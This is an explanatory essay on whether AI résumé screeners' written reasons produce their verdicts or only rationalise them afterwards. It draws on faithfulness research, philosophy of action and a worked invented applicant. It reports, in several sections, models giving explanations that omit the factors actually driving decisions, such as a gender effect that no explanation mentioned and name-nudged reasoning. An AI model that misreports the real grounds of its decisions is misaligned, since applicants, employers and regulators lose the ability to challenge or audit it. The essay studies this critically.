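# Whether an AI hiring screener's reasons produce its decisions or only explain them afterwards

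## How AI screening systems produce verdicts and written reasons

AI screening systems sort job applications before, or instead of, a first human reading. A typical system takes a résumé and a job description and returns a label such as "advance" or "reject", a numerical score, or a place in a ranking. Many also return a few sentences explaining the result. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces the technology from two-sided recommendation methods of the mid-2000s, through neural networks trained on past applications, to today's large language models, which can read a résumé as ordinary text and write about it.

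SHRM, the American human resources association, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting (*The State of AI in HR 2026*). The share that use it for screening is presumably lower, because the figure also covers tasks like writing job adverts and scheduling interviews, but SHRM lists screening and matching résumés among the most common uses.

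Vendors are careful to distinguish their software's output from the employer's decision. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson for Workday, which faces a discrimination lawsuit over its screening tools, said that those tools make no hiring decisions. The distinction is useful here, whatever its legal worth. In what follows, a *verdict* is the system's output on a candidate, and the hiring decision is what the employer then does. *Stated reasons* are any text the system produces as grounds for its verdict, whether generated before or after it.

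Ruth Adeyemi, an invented applicant, applies for a mid-level IT post. She has nine years in systems administration, the last two as lead of a three-person team, and a fourteen-month gap in her employment history. The employer's screening system returns "reject", with the explanation "limited leadership experience". The explanation is plausible, since two years in charge of three people isn't much, but it may have had no part in the rejection. The system might have rejected her because of the gap, the phrasing of her résumé, or conceivably her name. At least five designs of screening system could have given that explanation, and they differ in what the system produces first.

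### Writing one token at a time

A large language model produces text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. In symbols, the model supplies

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the probability of the next token $x_t$ given all the earlier ones. Nothing to the right of position $t$ enters the calculation.

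A model turns input into output by computing *activations*, long lists of numbers, at every token position. These hold whatever information the model has extracted from the résumé, and the computation at later positions can draw on them. A person can't read them like a sentence. After the model has processed the whole application, its activations hold a great deal of information about the candidate, and they could in principle determine the verdict before the model writes a word.

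A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before it gives its verdict or answer. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so this text can serve as working memory. The model can write down an intermediate result and build on it, which helps with arithmetic and other multi-step problems. Users originally got a chain of thought by asking for one in the prompt. *Reasoning models* write one unprompted because their developers trained them, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to reason in text, often at length, before answering. Researchers usually call this text a trace.

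The order in which a system writes its verdict and reasons is therefore some evidence of whether the reasons caused the verdict. A token can influence only what comes after it. If a response begins with "reject" and then gives "limited leadership experience" as the reason, the written reason did not cause the verdict. A reason written before the verdict could have caused it, but the order alone doesn't show that it did.

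The argument applies to a single run of the model. If a vendor feeds the explanation back in for a second evaluation, the explanation comes before the second verdict and can influence it. An explanation that came too late to affect the verdict can still affect the hiring decision, since a recruiter may read it before choosing whom to interview.

### A score from one program, an explanation from another

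Some systems split the work: one component calculates the verdict and another puts it into words. Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026), in *JobMatchAI*, built a research system of this kind in which anyone can follow the scoring. (They demonstrated it by ranking jobs for job seekers, but a similar calculation could rank applicants for a job.) The score for candidate $c$ and job $j$ is a weighted sum,

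$$U(c,j) = \sum_f w_f \, \phi_f(c,j),$$

where each factor score $\phi_f$ lies between 0 and 1. By default skill match has a weight of 0.35, experience 0.25, location 0.15, salary 0.10, similarity of the two texts 0.10 and company fit 0.05. A language model then receives the six factor scores, along with supporting links from a database of related skills, and writes a short narrative. It never receives the résumé.

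The score is complete before the narrative begins, so the narrative cannot have produced it. The narrative can still be accurate, because the language model works from the factors that went into the score. Vyas and colleagues checked 95 narratives and found no unsupported claims. In 91 of those cases at least one factor had scored below 0.5, and 86 of the 91 narratives mentioned the weakness. The factor that contributed most to the score appeared in only 67 of the 95, though the check relied on keywords and may have missed paraphrases. Most of the omissions were in narratives for middling and poor matches, which focused on what was wrong with the match. That seems forgivable, since someone with a low score mostly wants to know what lowered it.

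Adeyemi's explanation would be harder to defend in this system because none of the six factors measures leadership. The closest is the experience score, which drops as the gap between the candidate's seniority and the job's widens. "Limited leadership experience" would be an interpretation of a score that measures something else.

Commercial products also pair a learned score with a separate display of reasons. Eightfold's machine-learned match score runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, and recruiters can see a breakdown by skill, work and job-title relevance. Eightfold says the breakdown explains how the model derived the score, but does not specify how it computes the breakdown. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* describes a grade that adjusts to each employer's record of moving candidates forward and declining them, and that comes with a report card. The card may omit some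 of the grading elements until enough candidates for a vacancy have been moved forward and declined, typically 20 of each. In such products the reasons describe a calculation that has already finished, and their accuracy depends on whether the display draws on the quantities that the scoring model used.

### Verdict first, reasons second

A single language model can produce both a verdict and written reasons in one response. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, studied this set-up at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that Malt uses on its platform, rate how well synthetic freelancer profiles fitted synthetic project descriptions. They prompted the model to write a score out of ten on one line and a justification of at most two sentences below it, so it generated the score before any of the justification.

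Hoffmann and colleagues note that asking a model to explain its reasoning improves performance on complex tasks, and they cite the research that introduced chain-of-thought prompting. In that research the reasoning precedes the answer. Here it follows, and it can't have improved a score that the model had already written. (The *request* for a justification is a different matter. It sits in the prompt, ahead of the score, and might well shift it.)

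The justification may still report the real grounds for the score, because the model can draw on the activations it computed when it processed the profile and produced the score. The model may instead do what any outsider could do with a résumé and a score of four out of ten, which is to find some feature consistent with that score. Both processes can produce exactly the same text. Adeyemi's case shows how easily an outsider could write such a reason, because most applicants for a mid-level post have led only small teams for short periods, if they have led any, and "limited leadership experience" would fit nearly all of them.

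### Reasons first, verdict second

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés in which they had either made one candidate better qualified or kept the qualifications equal. They told the models to "briefly justify your choice in 1-2 sentences" and only then to output "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN". Swapping these two lines of the prompt would put the verdict before the reason.

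The model writes its justification before its choice, so the justification is part of its input when it chooses and can affect the choice. Whether it does is unclear. The model may compare the candidates as it writes, or its activations may favour one candidate so strongly by the end of the second résumé that the justification doesn't change the choice. The prompt's wording somewhat encourages the second possibility, since people normally justify choices they have already made. Castleman and colleagues got similar results with two rewordings, but both still ask for the explanation first, so the comparison doesn't show how the order affects the results.

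An employer who buys a screening product may be unable to find out whether it generates the decision or the reasons first. Employ, a recruiting software company, offers a tool called Talent Fit in three of its products, JazzHR, Lever and Jobvite. According to Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief*, the tool removes identifying details from the résumé, prompts another company's language model to compare it with the job description, and returns a yes-or-no decision on fit along with the candidate's strengths, key considerations and points to clarify. The brief doesn't specify which part the model generates first. Employ also reserves the right to change models and doesn't normally notify customers when it does. If it switched to a reasoning model, that model would generate a reasoning trace before both the decision and the explanation, but the recruiter's screen could look the same.

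### A hidden trace and a visible summary

Developers of reasoning models do not always show users the trace. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it withheld the raw trace and showed users a model-written summary. A screening product built on such a model involves up to three texts: the trace, the verdict with any explanation, and the summary of the trace. The applicant would see the explanation or the summary, if anything.

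Hidden reasoning complicates what can be inferred from a verdict-first format. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) uses a prompt that requires the number of the better of two profiles, followed by a very short summary explaining the decision. But it runs the prompt on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that writes a trace before any visible output. The explanation still cannot have caused the verdict, but it may report reasoning that came before the verdict and perhaps caused it. Reasons-first prompts have the same complication. Castleman and colleagues' nine models include Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both capable of hidden reasoning. When such a model uses it, even an opening justification comes after a trace that nobody outside the developer can read.

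The visible text therefore gives the real grounds only if the trace influenced the verdict and the text represents the trace accurately. Either condition can fail without the other. Adeyemi's fourteen-month gap might come up repeatedly in the trace and leadership only once, while the summary mentions only leadership. The trace could then have produced the rejection even though the reason she receives misdescribes it. The summary might also accurately describe a trace that had no effect on the verdict.

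### A rubric that ordinary code adds up

Some designers avoid asking a language model for an overall verdict. A yes or no can hide differences in how a model rates résumés. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on résumés with known qualifications. For a backend software post, they deleted the evidence for three required qualifications, including SQL, the standard database language. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. But when it had to answer yes or no, it shortlisted every version of the résumé every time. If it had praised the candidate's SQL as a reason for shortlisting, that reason would have made no difference to the decision, since the model also shortlisted the version without SQL.

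A rubric breaks the judgement into items, as in the research prototype described in UNU Campus Computing Centre's *AI-Assisted CV Screening*. The prototype comes from the United Nations University, which doesn't use it for actual hiring. A language model extracts findings from the application, such as which required skills it documents, and ordinary Python code then computes the scores. For example, the code calculates the required-skills score by multiplying the base ratio by two adjustments, one for how recent the skills are and one for the applicant's questionnaire answers. The language model cannot override the result. The designers gave the scoring to code because language models make confident arithmetic mistakes, and the prototype records how often the model's own stated score differs from the computed one.

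Some commercial screening tools also use rubrics. In Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, a recruiter defines up to 50 criteria, and the software marks each applicant as meeting, not meeting or undecided on each one and gives its reasoning. Recruiters can sort applicants by the percentage of criteria they meet. Greenhouse sells a related tool in which recruiters choose and weight the criteria. Its software places candidates in categories from "Strong" to "Limited" and doesn't reject anyone automatically. Employers can export each candidate's category and the reasoning behind it.

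Suppose Adeyemi's employer uses ten equally weighted criteria and rejects everyone who scores below 75%. She meets seven, which gives her 70%, and leadership is one of the three she fails. If she had passed leadership, she would have scored 80% and advanced, so in this case the leadership mark did help determine the verdict. Anyone with the marks and the cut-off can confirm this with simple arithmetic. Passing either of the other two failed criteria would also have changed the result, so an explanation that mentions only leadership leaves out two marks that mattered equally.

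The arithmetic doesn't explain why the model marked her down on leadership. Each mark is itself a verdict with stated reasons, which the model may have written before or after the mark. Recruitee, which sells a similar tool, presents the text beside each criterion as the AI's explanation "for how it reached its conclusion". That is a claim about what caused the mark, and the layout of a rubric doesn't establish it.

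The marks are also sometimes wrong. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications and had the models label each one as present, absent or unclear, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even if code adds up marks like these correctly, the total will include their errors. It will also reflect any influence on the marks that the rubric doesn't list. If Adeyemi's employment gap made the model a little harsher on several criteria, the gap would lower her total without appearing anywhere in the record.

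## What separates reasons that produce a verdict from reasons supplied for it

"Limited leadership experience" may be a good reason to reject Ruth Adeyemi for a mid-level IT post, and it may also be the reason the system rejected her. Either claim could be true without the other. A recruiter can judge whether the reason is good by comparing her résumé with the job description. To find out whether the system rejected her for that reason, the recruiter needs evidence about how the system reached its verdict, which her résumé doesn't contain.

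The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a similar distinction for human action. Normative reasons justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, while motivating reasons are those that the person acting takes to justify it and that guide her. Whether a language model can have motives is disputed, so the definitions used here don't assume that it can. For a screening system, a *justifying reason* is one that would support the verdict if somebody had to defend it. An *operative factor* is a feature of the application that, if changed, would alter the verdict or its probability. Adeyemi's name could be an operative factor even though it couldn't justify the verdict.

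### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

The most influential account of the difference comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the debate, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. His opponents held that giving someone's reason explains an action by redescribing it. For example, a driver's raised arm makes sense once we learn that he was signalling a turn.

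Davidson accepted that reasons do this but thought it left something out. Suppose the driver is approaching a turn, knows he ought to signal, and raises his arm. He has a reason that fits what he did, but he may have raised his arm for another purpose, such as waving to a friend. For the turn to be his reason, he must have raised his arm *because* of it, and Davidson argued that the ordinary notion of cause offers the only promising account of that "because". On his analysis, a person's reason consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. The two explain the action only if they caused it.

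Davidson also imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the act, and the poisoner may be wrong about which one made him do it. So a reason can fit the action, and the person can sincerely offer it, without its being the reason that operated. (Davidson called every explanation of an action by the agent's reason a "rationalization", with no hint of insincerity. That is close to the opposite of *post-hoc rationalisation*, which here means stated reasons that a system composes to fit a verdict it reached without them.)

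Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, takes Davidson's main ground for the causal view to be the lack of any real alternative. That argument is only as good as the search for alternatives. This limitation matters less for software than for people, because nobody doubts that a screening system's verdicts have causes, and the question is what those causes are.

A later objection, which Davidson himself raised in his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act", applies more directly to software. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would also make sense of it, yet he didn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally. The reason therefore has to cause the action in the right way,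 and, as Speaks notes, the difficulty is saying what that way is.

Written reasoning can also cause a verdict in the wrong way, through something other than its content. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which adding meaningless tokens, such as rows of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed, apparently by giving them more room to compute. A screening model might similarly reject Adeyemi more often after writing a paragraph about leadership because the paragraph is long or its tone is gloomy, not because of what it says about leadership. A tester could check by swapping in a paragraph of the same length and tone about something irrelevant. This rules out one obvious way for the text to matter without its content mattering, though it doesn't solve the philosophers' problem.

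### The two routes from an application to a verdict

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a model's reasoning as a causal graph, and the graph transfers easily to hiring. It has three nodes: the features of the application, the chain of thought and the verdict. One arrow runs from the features to the chain of thought, because the model writes about what is in the résumé. Another runs from the chain of thought to the verdict. A third runs from the features straight to the verdict:

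$$\text{features} \to \text{chain of thought} \to \text{verdict}, \qquad \text{features} \to \text{verdict}.$$

The direct arrow is there because the model can still use its activations from the résumé when it writes "reject". The part of a factor's influence that passes through the chain of thought is its *indirect effect*, and the rest is its *direct effect*. Adeyemi's employment gap could have both, if mentioning it as a mild concern in the chain of thought makes rejection more likely and the activations also do so regardless of what the model has written.

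If a system writes its verdict before its explanation, the explanation depends on the application and the verdict but has no effect on either.

Reading a screener's output doesn't show whether its stated reasons influenced its decision. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point about models that produce an intermediate step and then a solution. Even when the whole chain is consistent, an observer can't distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation that lacks the expected causal links. To tell, a researcher has to change the intermediate step and see whether the solution changes too.

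Asking experienced recruiters whether an explanation sounds right is a poor test of whether it describes how the screener reached its decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure only plausibility, because people who already understood how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation.

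Faithfulness is the usual term in this literature, but researchers define it differently. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that definitions were often unique to a single paper, and *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, still finds no consensus. Four narrower properties are more useful for screening. Pre-commitment and text dependence concern how the written reasons relate to the verdict, while completeness and soundness concern whether the reasons name the right features of the application.

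### Pre-commitment and text dependence

A verdict is *pre-committed* if the model settles it internally before writing the chain of thought. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) define pre-committed answers this way in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* and call the writing that follows post-hoc reasoning.

A model's verdict can be predictable even if the model hasn't settled on it before writing. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper gets the same product every time, but doesn't know it before starting. A screening model could likewise reject Adeyemi in every run and still work out the rejection in the text each time. Evidence that the verdict was settled beforehand has to come from somewhere else, such as the model's activations just before it starts to write.

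A verdict has *text dependence* if changing the chain of thought changes the verdict. Jia and colleagues use *sufficiency* for the weaker property that a reader could guess the verdict from the text. They point out that a model can answer directly from the prompt and still write a chain of thought that fits its answer perfectly. Anyone who reads three sentences about Adeyemi's thin leadership record will expect a rejection, whether or not those sentences helped produce it.

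A single verdict can show both pre-commitment and text dependence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates whether a model needs its chain of thought from whether a mistaken chain of thought constrains what the model writes next. Cox and colleagues tested both on five small models that had to spot anachronisms in statements about history. No model changed more than a fifth of its answers when they replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis, but every model changed more than half when they substituted mistaken reasoning that implied the opposite answer. These models could evidently form an answer without the text and still give it up when the text implied a different one.

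A screening system could behave the same way. Its decision to reject Adeyemi might be settled before it writes anything, yet it might still advance her if someone inserted a glowing paragraph about her leadership that it would never write on its own. Whether the text "could have changed" the verdict therefore depends a good deal on which changes count, particularly whether they include text the model would not have written itself.

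Failing to find text dependence can also mislead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 12 when asked for the square root of 144, and still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its working. The step may have had no effect on the original answer, or it may have contributed, because models often have several internal routes to the same answer and another can take over when one is blocked. Text dependence shows what would happen if the text were different, which is good but not conclusive evidence of what the text did.

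### Completeness and soundness

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, define both properties by causal effect. Let $O$ be the set of operative factors in an application and $S$ the set of factors that the stated reasons cite. The stated reasons are *complete* if they leave out no operative factor, and *sound* if every factor they cite is operative:

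$$\text{complete: } O \subseteq S, \qquad\qquad \text{sound: } S \subseteq O.$$

Soundness and completeness don't imply each other. Reasons that list everything in the résumé would be complete but almost certainly unsound, because some of what they list would have had no effect on the decision. If five factors produced the decision, reasons that cite only one of them would be sound but badly incomplete.

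Language models pick their words partly at random, so a factor may change how often a verdict occurs without changing it every time. For a system that either advances or rejects, a natural measure of a factor's effect is

$$\left|\, p(\text{reject} \mid x) - p(\text{reject} \mid x') \,\right|,$$

where $x$ is the original application and $x'$ is the same application with only that factor changed. Luo and colleagues use a more general measure, total variation distance, which reduces to this when there are two possible verdicts.

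An earlier experiment by Matton and colleagues illustrates incompleteness. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, compared two candidates for a nursing job 100 times. It preferred a 54-year-old man to a 26-year-old woman in 26% of the trials. When the experimenters swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Gender therefore shifted the result by 44 percentage points, but none of the explanations mentioned it, so they were incomplete. Most credited the candidates' traits and skills, and most also credited age. The explanations may also have been unsound, but the swap can't show whether age and skills affected the choice, because it left them unchanged.

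Strict completeness is close to unattainable. Almost any edit to a résumé, even to its punctuation, could slightly change the probability of rejection, and no usable explanation could list every such influence. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues likewise ask only that a chain of thought disclose the critical causes. In practice, an auditor has to choose a minimum effect, say five percentage points, and check whether the reasons omit any influence above it. The right minimum probably varies by factor, because a two-point effect of an applicant's name is a serious problem across thousands of applications and a two-point effect of font choice is not.

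Other papers define "sound" and "complete" differently. Barez and colleagues call reasoning sound when it meets the appropriate standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or legal rules. A model that rejected Adeyemi for a bad reason and reported that reason would be sound by Luo and colleagues' definition but unsound by theirs. Jia and colleagues call a chain of thought complete when someone who has read it would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt ($I(P;A \mid C) \approx 0$). This condition rules out a direct route from prompt to answer, but the chain of thought can still omit things that influenced it.

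### Four hard cases

Suppose first that the job includes work for which the law requires a licence, and that Adeyemi doesn't have one. The model writes that she lacks the licence and then rejects her. With the licence she would advance. Without it, nothing else in her application could save her, and neither could the text: if someone rewrote the chain of thought to praise her, the model would still reject her. The model settled the verdict as soon as it had processed the application, so there is pre-commitment and no text dependence. The stated reason is nevertheless complete and sound. (If the model had added "and limited leadership experience", the reasons would have been unsound, since no amount of leadership would have got her through.)

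Nothing seems wrong with this system. An employer presumably doesn't want a model whose reasoning can lead it to ignore a legal requirement. Cox and colleagues describe a similar tension for questions so easy that a model can answer them without reasoning. If someone inserts a mistake into its reasoning, the model can follow the mistake to a wrong answer or ignore the reasoning and give the right one. Ignoring the reasoning seems preferable, though it is unfaithful by many definitions.

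In another version of the case, there is no licence requirement, and a separate scoring model rejects Adeyemi because of her fourteen-month employment gap. A language model then receives the résumé and the word "reject", searches for a weakness, and writes "fourteen-month gap in employment". This explanation is by definition a post-hoc rationalisation, because the verdict came first and could not have depended on it. It is also correct, because it names the one factor that caused the rejection and no others.

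This explanation has the same four properties as the one about the licence, but it deserves less trust. In the licence case, the same information led to both the rejection and the text, so the text would have been different if Adeyemi had held a licence. Here the writer would have cited the gap whether or not it affected the score. The next applicant with a gap may have been rejected for another reason and will still receive the same explanation. Completeness and soundness describe the reasons given for one verdict. How far to rely on a system's explanations in general depends on how often they have these properties, and one accurate explanation is little evidence of that.

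In the third case, the model reads Adeyemi's application, writes that two years in charge of three people is thin preparation for the post, and rejects her because of what it has written. When a tester changes only her name, the model more often writes that two years of leading a team is solid preparation, and it advances her. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call chains of thought biased in this way by hidden information "nudged reasoning", and they report related shifts when names on résumés change.

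The verdict in this case depends on the text, and the model had not settled it beforehand. The reasons are sound, because more leadership experience would have helped her, but incomplete, because they omit her name. The chain of thought could still count as complete by Jia and colleagues' definition, because the name affects the verdict only through what the model writes. Once the text is known, knowing the name doesn't help predict the verdict. The system would therefore pass a check for direct shortcuts. A recruiter who read the reasoning would probably pass it too, since "thin" and "solid" are both defensible descriptions of the same two years.

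The last case is the explanation Adeyemi received. The model writes "limited leadership experience" and rejects her. A tester edits her résumé to give her five years managing ten people, and the model rejects her just as often. Suppose the employment gap had determined the rejection before the model wrote anything, and editing the model's text would not have changed the decision. Then the stated reasons are unsound because they include a factor that made no difference, and incomplete because they omit the one that did.

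Editing the résumé is not enough to establish all of this. The model might write "limited leadership experience" about almost everyone, including people who have led large teams, and then reject them because of that phrase. Editing the résumé would not change the verdict, but deleting the phrase would. The reason would therefore produce the verdict despite being an unreliable description of the application.

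Leadership may also have mattered alongside something else. If Adeyemi meets six criteria instead of seven on the ten-criterion rubric with a 75% cut-off, passing leadership would raise her from 60% to 70%, which still isn't enough. The same is true of each of the other three criteria she fails. None of the four marks is operative for the rejection when changed alone, although together they plainly caused it. A tester can catch this by changing factors in pairs, since any two passes would take her to 80%. Checking the score also helps, because it changes even when the rejection doesn't.

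With the leadership case in its simplest version, where the gap had settled everything, the four cases compare as follows.

| Case | Pre-commitment | Text dependence | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing licence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Later explanation that happens to name the true factor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning tilted by the applicant's name | No | Yes | No | Yes |
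| Cited weakness that makes no difference | Yes | No | No | No |

Reasons can therefore produce a verdict, explain it, do both, or do neither. The reasoning tilted by Adeyemi's name produces her rejection but explains it poorly. The text about the licence explains the rejection perfectly but plays no part in producing it. "Limited leadership experience", in the version in the table, does neither. A system's reasons could do both if it worked out the verdict in text that disclosed every factor of any importance.

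Different failures also need different fixes. For incomplete explanations, Luo and colleagues propose changing the verdict to fit the explanation. A second model deletes from the input whatever the explanation didn't credit, and the original model then judges what is left. In the tilted-reasoning case, this would remove Adeyemi's name, as it should. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does nothing about reasons that cite irrelevant factors. It also works best when explanations are fairly full, because applying it to one as short as "limited leadership experience" would delete most of her résumé.

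## Why accountability depends on which kind of reasons an applicant gets

Suppose Ruth Adeyemi disputes the claim that she has "limited leadership experience". She managed a shop with ten staff for five years before moving into IT, but left this off her résumé because it seemed irrelevant. She sends the employer the details and asks it to screen her again. If leadership experience affected the decision, the new information could get her through. If her fourteen-month employment gap determined the result, the system will reject her again, and she won't know why the new information didn't help.

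Cases like this support a general argument:

1. Holding a decision-maker to account requires that the people it affects can challenge its reasons.
2. A successful challenge should be able to change the verdict.
3. Challenging a stated reason can change the verdict only if that reason names an operative factor.
4. Nothing ensures that a post-hoc rationalisation names an operative factor.
5. Applicants therefore can't rely on post-hoc rationalisations to hold a decision-maker to account.

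Few people would deny that applicants should be able to challenge the reasons they are given. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the usual arguments for keeping a human involved in automated decisions. A successful challenge to one reason shouldn't always change the verdict, because a rejection can rest on several grounds. If Adeyemi also lacked a licence that the job legally required, she should still be rejected even if she proved her leadership experience. But answering *every* stated reason should at least make rejection less likely, otherwise the appeal is a formality.

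An applicant can challenge a rejection on the wrong grounds, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the system rejects Adeyemi's application in 90 of 100 runs. Adding the shop job leaves that number unchanged, but adding a line explaining that the gap was parental leave lowers it to 30. Of the two challenges, only explaining the gap is likely to help her, and the explanation she received gives her no reason to try it.

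A partly correct explanation can also mislead an applicant. If she has to overturn two marks on a rubric to advance but the explanation names only one, she may prepare an appeal that can't succeed.

An explanation written after the verdict can still be useful. JobMatchAI's narratives came after the score but drew on the factor scores behind it, so anyone who disputed one of those factor scores would be disputing something that affected the verdict. The problem arises when the component that writes the explanation only has to find reasons that fit the verdict.

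### What Adeyemi, the employer and a regulator lose

Adeyemi's most obvious loss is the appeal, but she may also act on the explanation. She might pay for a management course, or apply only for junior posts, when one sentence about the gap would have helped her more. If other employers use the same product, she may get the same rejection from each. And if her sex or ethnic origin actually caused the rejection, an innocuous explanation makes her less likely to suspect it.

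When the stated reason didn't produce the rejection, the employer loses a candidate it might have wanted and a chance to fix the problem. For example, a screener might reject people for employment gaps, which the recruiters consider irrelevant, but give "limited leadership experience" as the reason. After seeing that reason on hundreds of rejections, the recruiters conclude that the leadership requirement is too strict and relax it. The system keeps rejecting people with gaps, but now gives some other common weakness as the reason. If a rejected applicant challenges the decision, the employer may have to defend a reason that it can't connect to the decision.

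A regulator who samples the explanations will find respectable reasons, such as missing skills or too few years in a similar role. The regulator could check each reason against the applicant's résumé, find no errors and pass the system, even if employment gaps had decided most of the cases.

### Whether a good justification is enough

Some would say it doesn't matter whether the reasons produced the decision, as long as they justify it well. A mathematician may guess a theorem a year before proving it, and the proof is no less valid. A judge may reach a conclusion on instinct but must still write an opinion, which the appeal court reviews. By the same logic, Adeyemi can fairly demand only that someone be able to defend her rejection. If two years in charge of three people really is too little experience for the post, how the software reached its decision is not her concern.

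This is right about a missing licence, which justifies the rejection whatever led the system to it. But most hiring reasons don't settle an application the way a proof settles a theorem. Limited leadership experience counts against Adeyemi to some degree, but whether it justifies rejecting her depends on how much weight it deserves, what else she offers and who else applied. If the system advanced twenty people with no more leadership experience than she has, and no greater strengths elsewhere, leadership doesn't justify treating her differently. To find that out, someone has to check whether leadership experience affected the system's decisions across applications, which is again a question about what caused them.

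A screener that looks for reasons after rejecting an applicant is also likely to find a respectable one, even if the applicant didn't deserve the rejection. Suppose it can choose from ten ordinary weaknesses, each of which appears in 30% of résumés independently of the others. About 97% of résumés will then contain at least one.

In a stronger version of this objection, the employer promises to treat the stated reasons as binding. If Adeyemi refutes the claim about leadership, the employer advances her, whatever the system would do on a second run. Leadership then affects the hiring decision even though it never affected the system's verdict. This would be a remedy for applicants who appeal, provided the employer can't answer a successful appeal with a new reason. It wouldn't help applicants who never appeal (probably most of them), and the employer still wouldn't learn what its system was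 doing.

### Whether statistics on outcomes can replace reasons

Someone worried mainly about discrimination might ignore stated reasons altogether, because an auditor can test for it without them. The auditor can compare how often a system advances men and women, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name. In the nursing experiment with GPT-3.5, swapping the candidates' genders showed that gender influenced the model's choices, though none of its explanations mentioned it. A regulator with a small budget should probably spend it on tests like these before reading any explanations.

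Comparisons between groups need large numbers of applicants, though. If a system advances 30% of one group and 25% of another, an auditor needs about 1,250 applicants from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Even if an auditor proved a disparity, Adeyemi couldn't infer from it whether it had affected her own application. A system that advances every group at the same rate could still have misread the dates on her résumé.

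The auditor also has to know which groups to compare. Sex and ethnicity are obvious candidates, but few auditors would think to compare people who have a fourteen-month employment gap with people who don't. Even if the rates differ, the auditor can't tell why from the rates alone, because the groups may also differ in their qualifications. Matched pairs solve that problem, but only for the features that somebody thought to vary.

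These audits may also never happen. Wilson and colleagues describe third-party fairness audits of hiring systems as "exceedingly rare", although the research they cite dates from 2020 and audits may have become more common since. An applicant can't run one herself, because she has only her own decision and whatever reasons came with it.

### How well human recruiters know their own reasons

The comparison with human recruiters is harder to answer because nobody tests whether a recruiter's stated reasons caused the decision, and psychologists have found that people's explanations of their own choices can be badly wrong.

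*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence that people can be wrong about why they made a choice. In one of their own studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. A similar study of 378 people, with four different nightgowns, also found a preference for the right-hand end.

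In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They more often said that Tide was well known or that their mothers used it.

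In the study closest to a job interview, some students watched a college teacher with a European accent answer questions warmly, and others watched him answer coldly. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both recordings, but most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said that all three had made them like him less, but in fact their dislike of him had lowered their opinion of his accent.

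Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would. A language model that looks through a résumé for a reason to fit the word "reject" would be doing roughly the same thing.

The evidence in Nisbett and Wilson's famous paper is uneven. They acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they say their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with smells. Critics soon argued that several related experiments used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of one showed people did have some access to the causes of their judgements. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson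 and colleagues, 2006) called the paper's legacy "mixed" because no experimental research programme was continuing its work.

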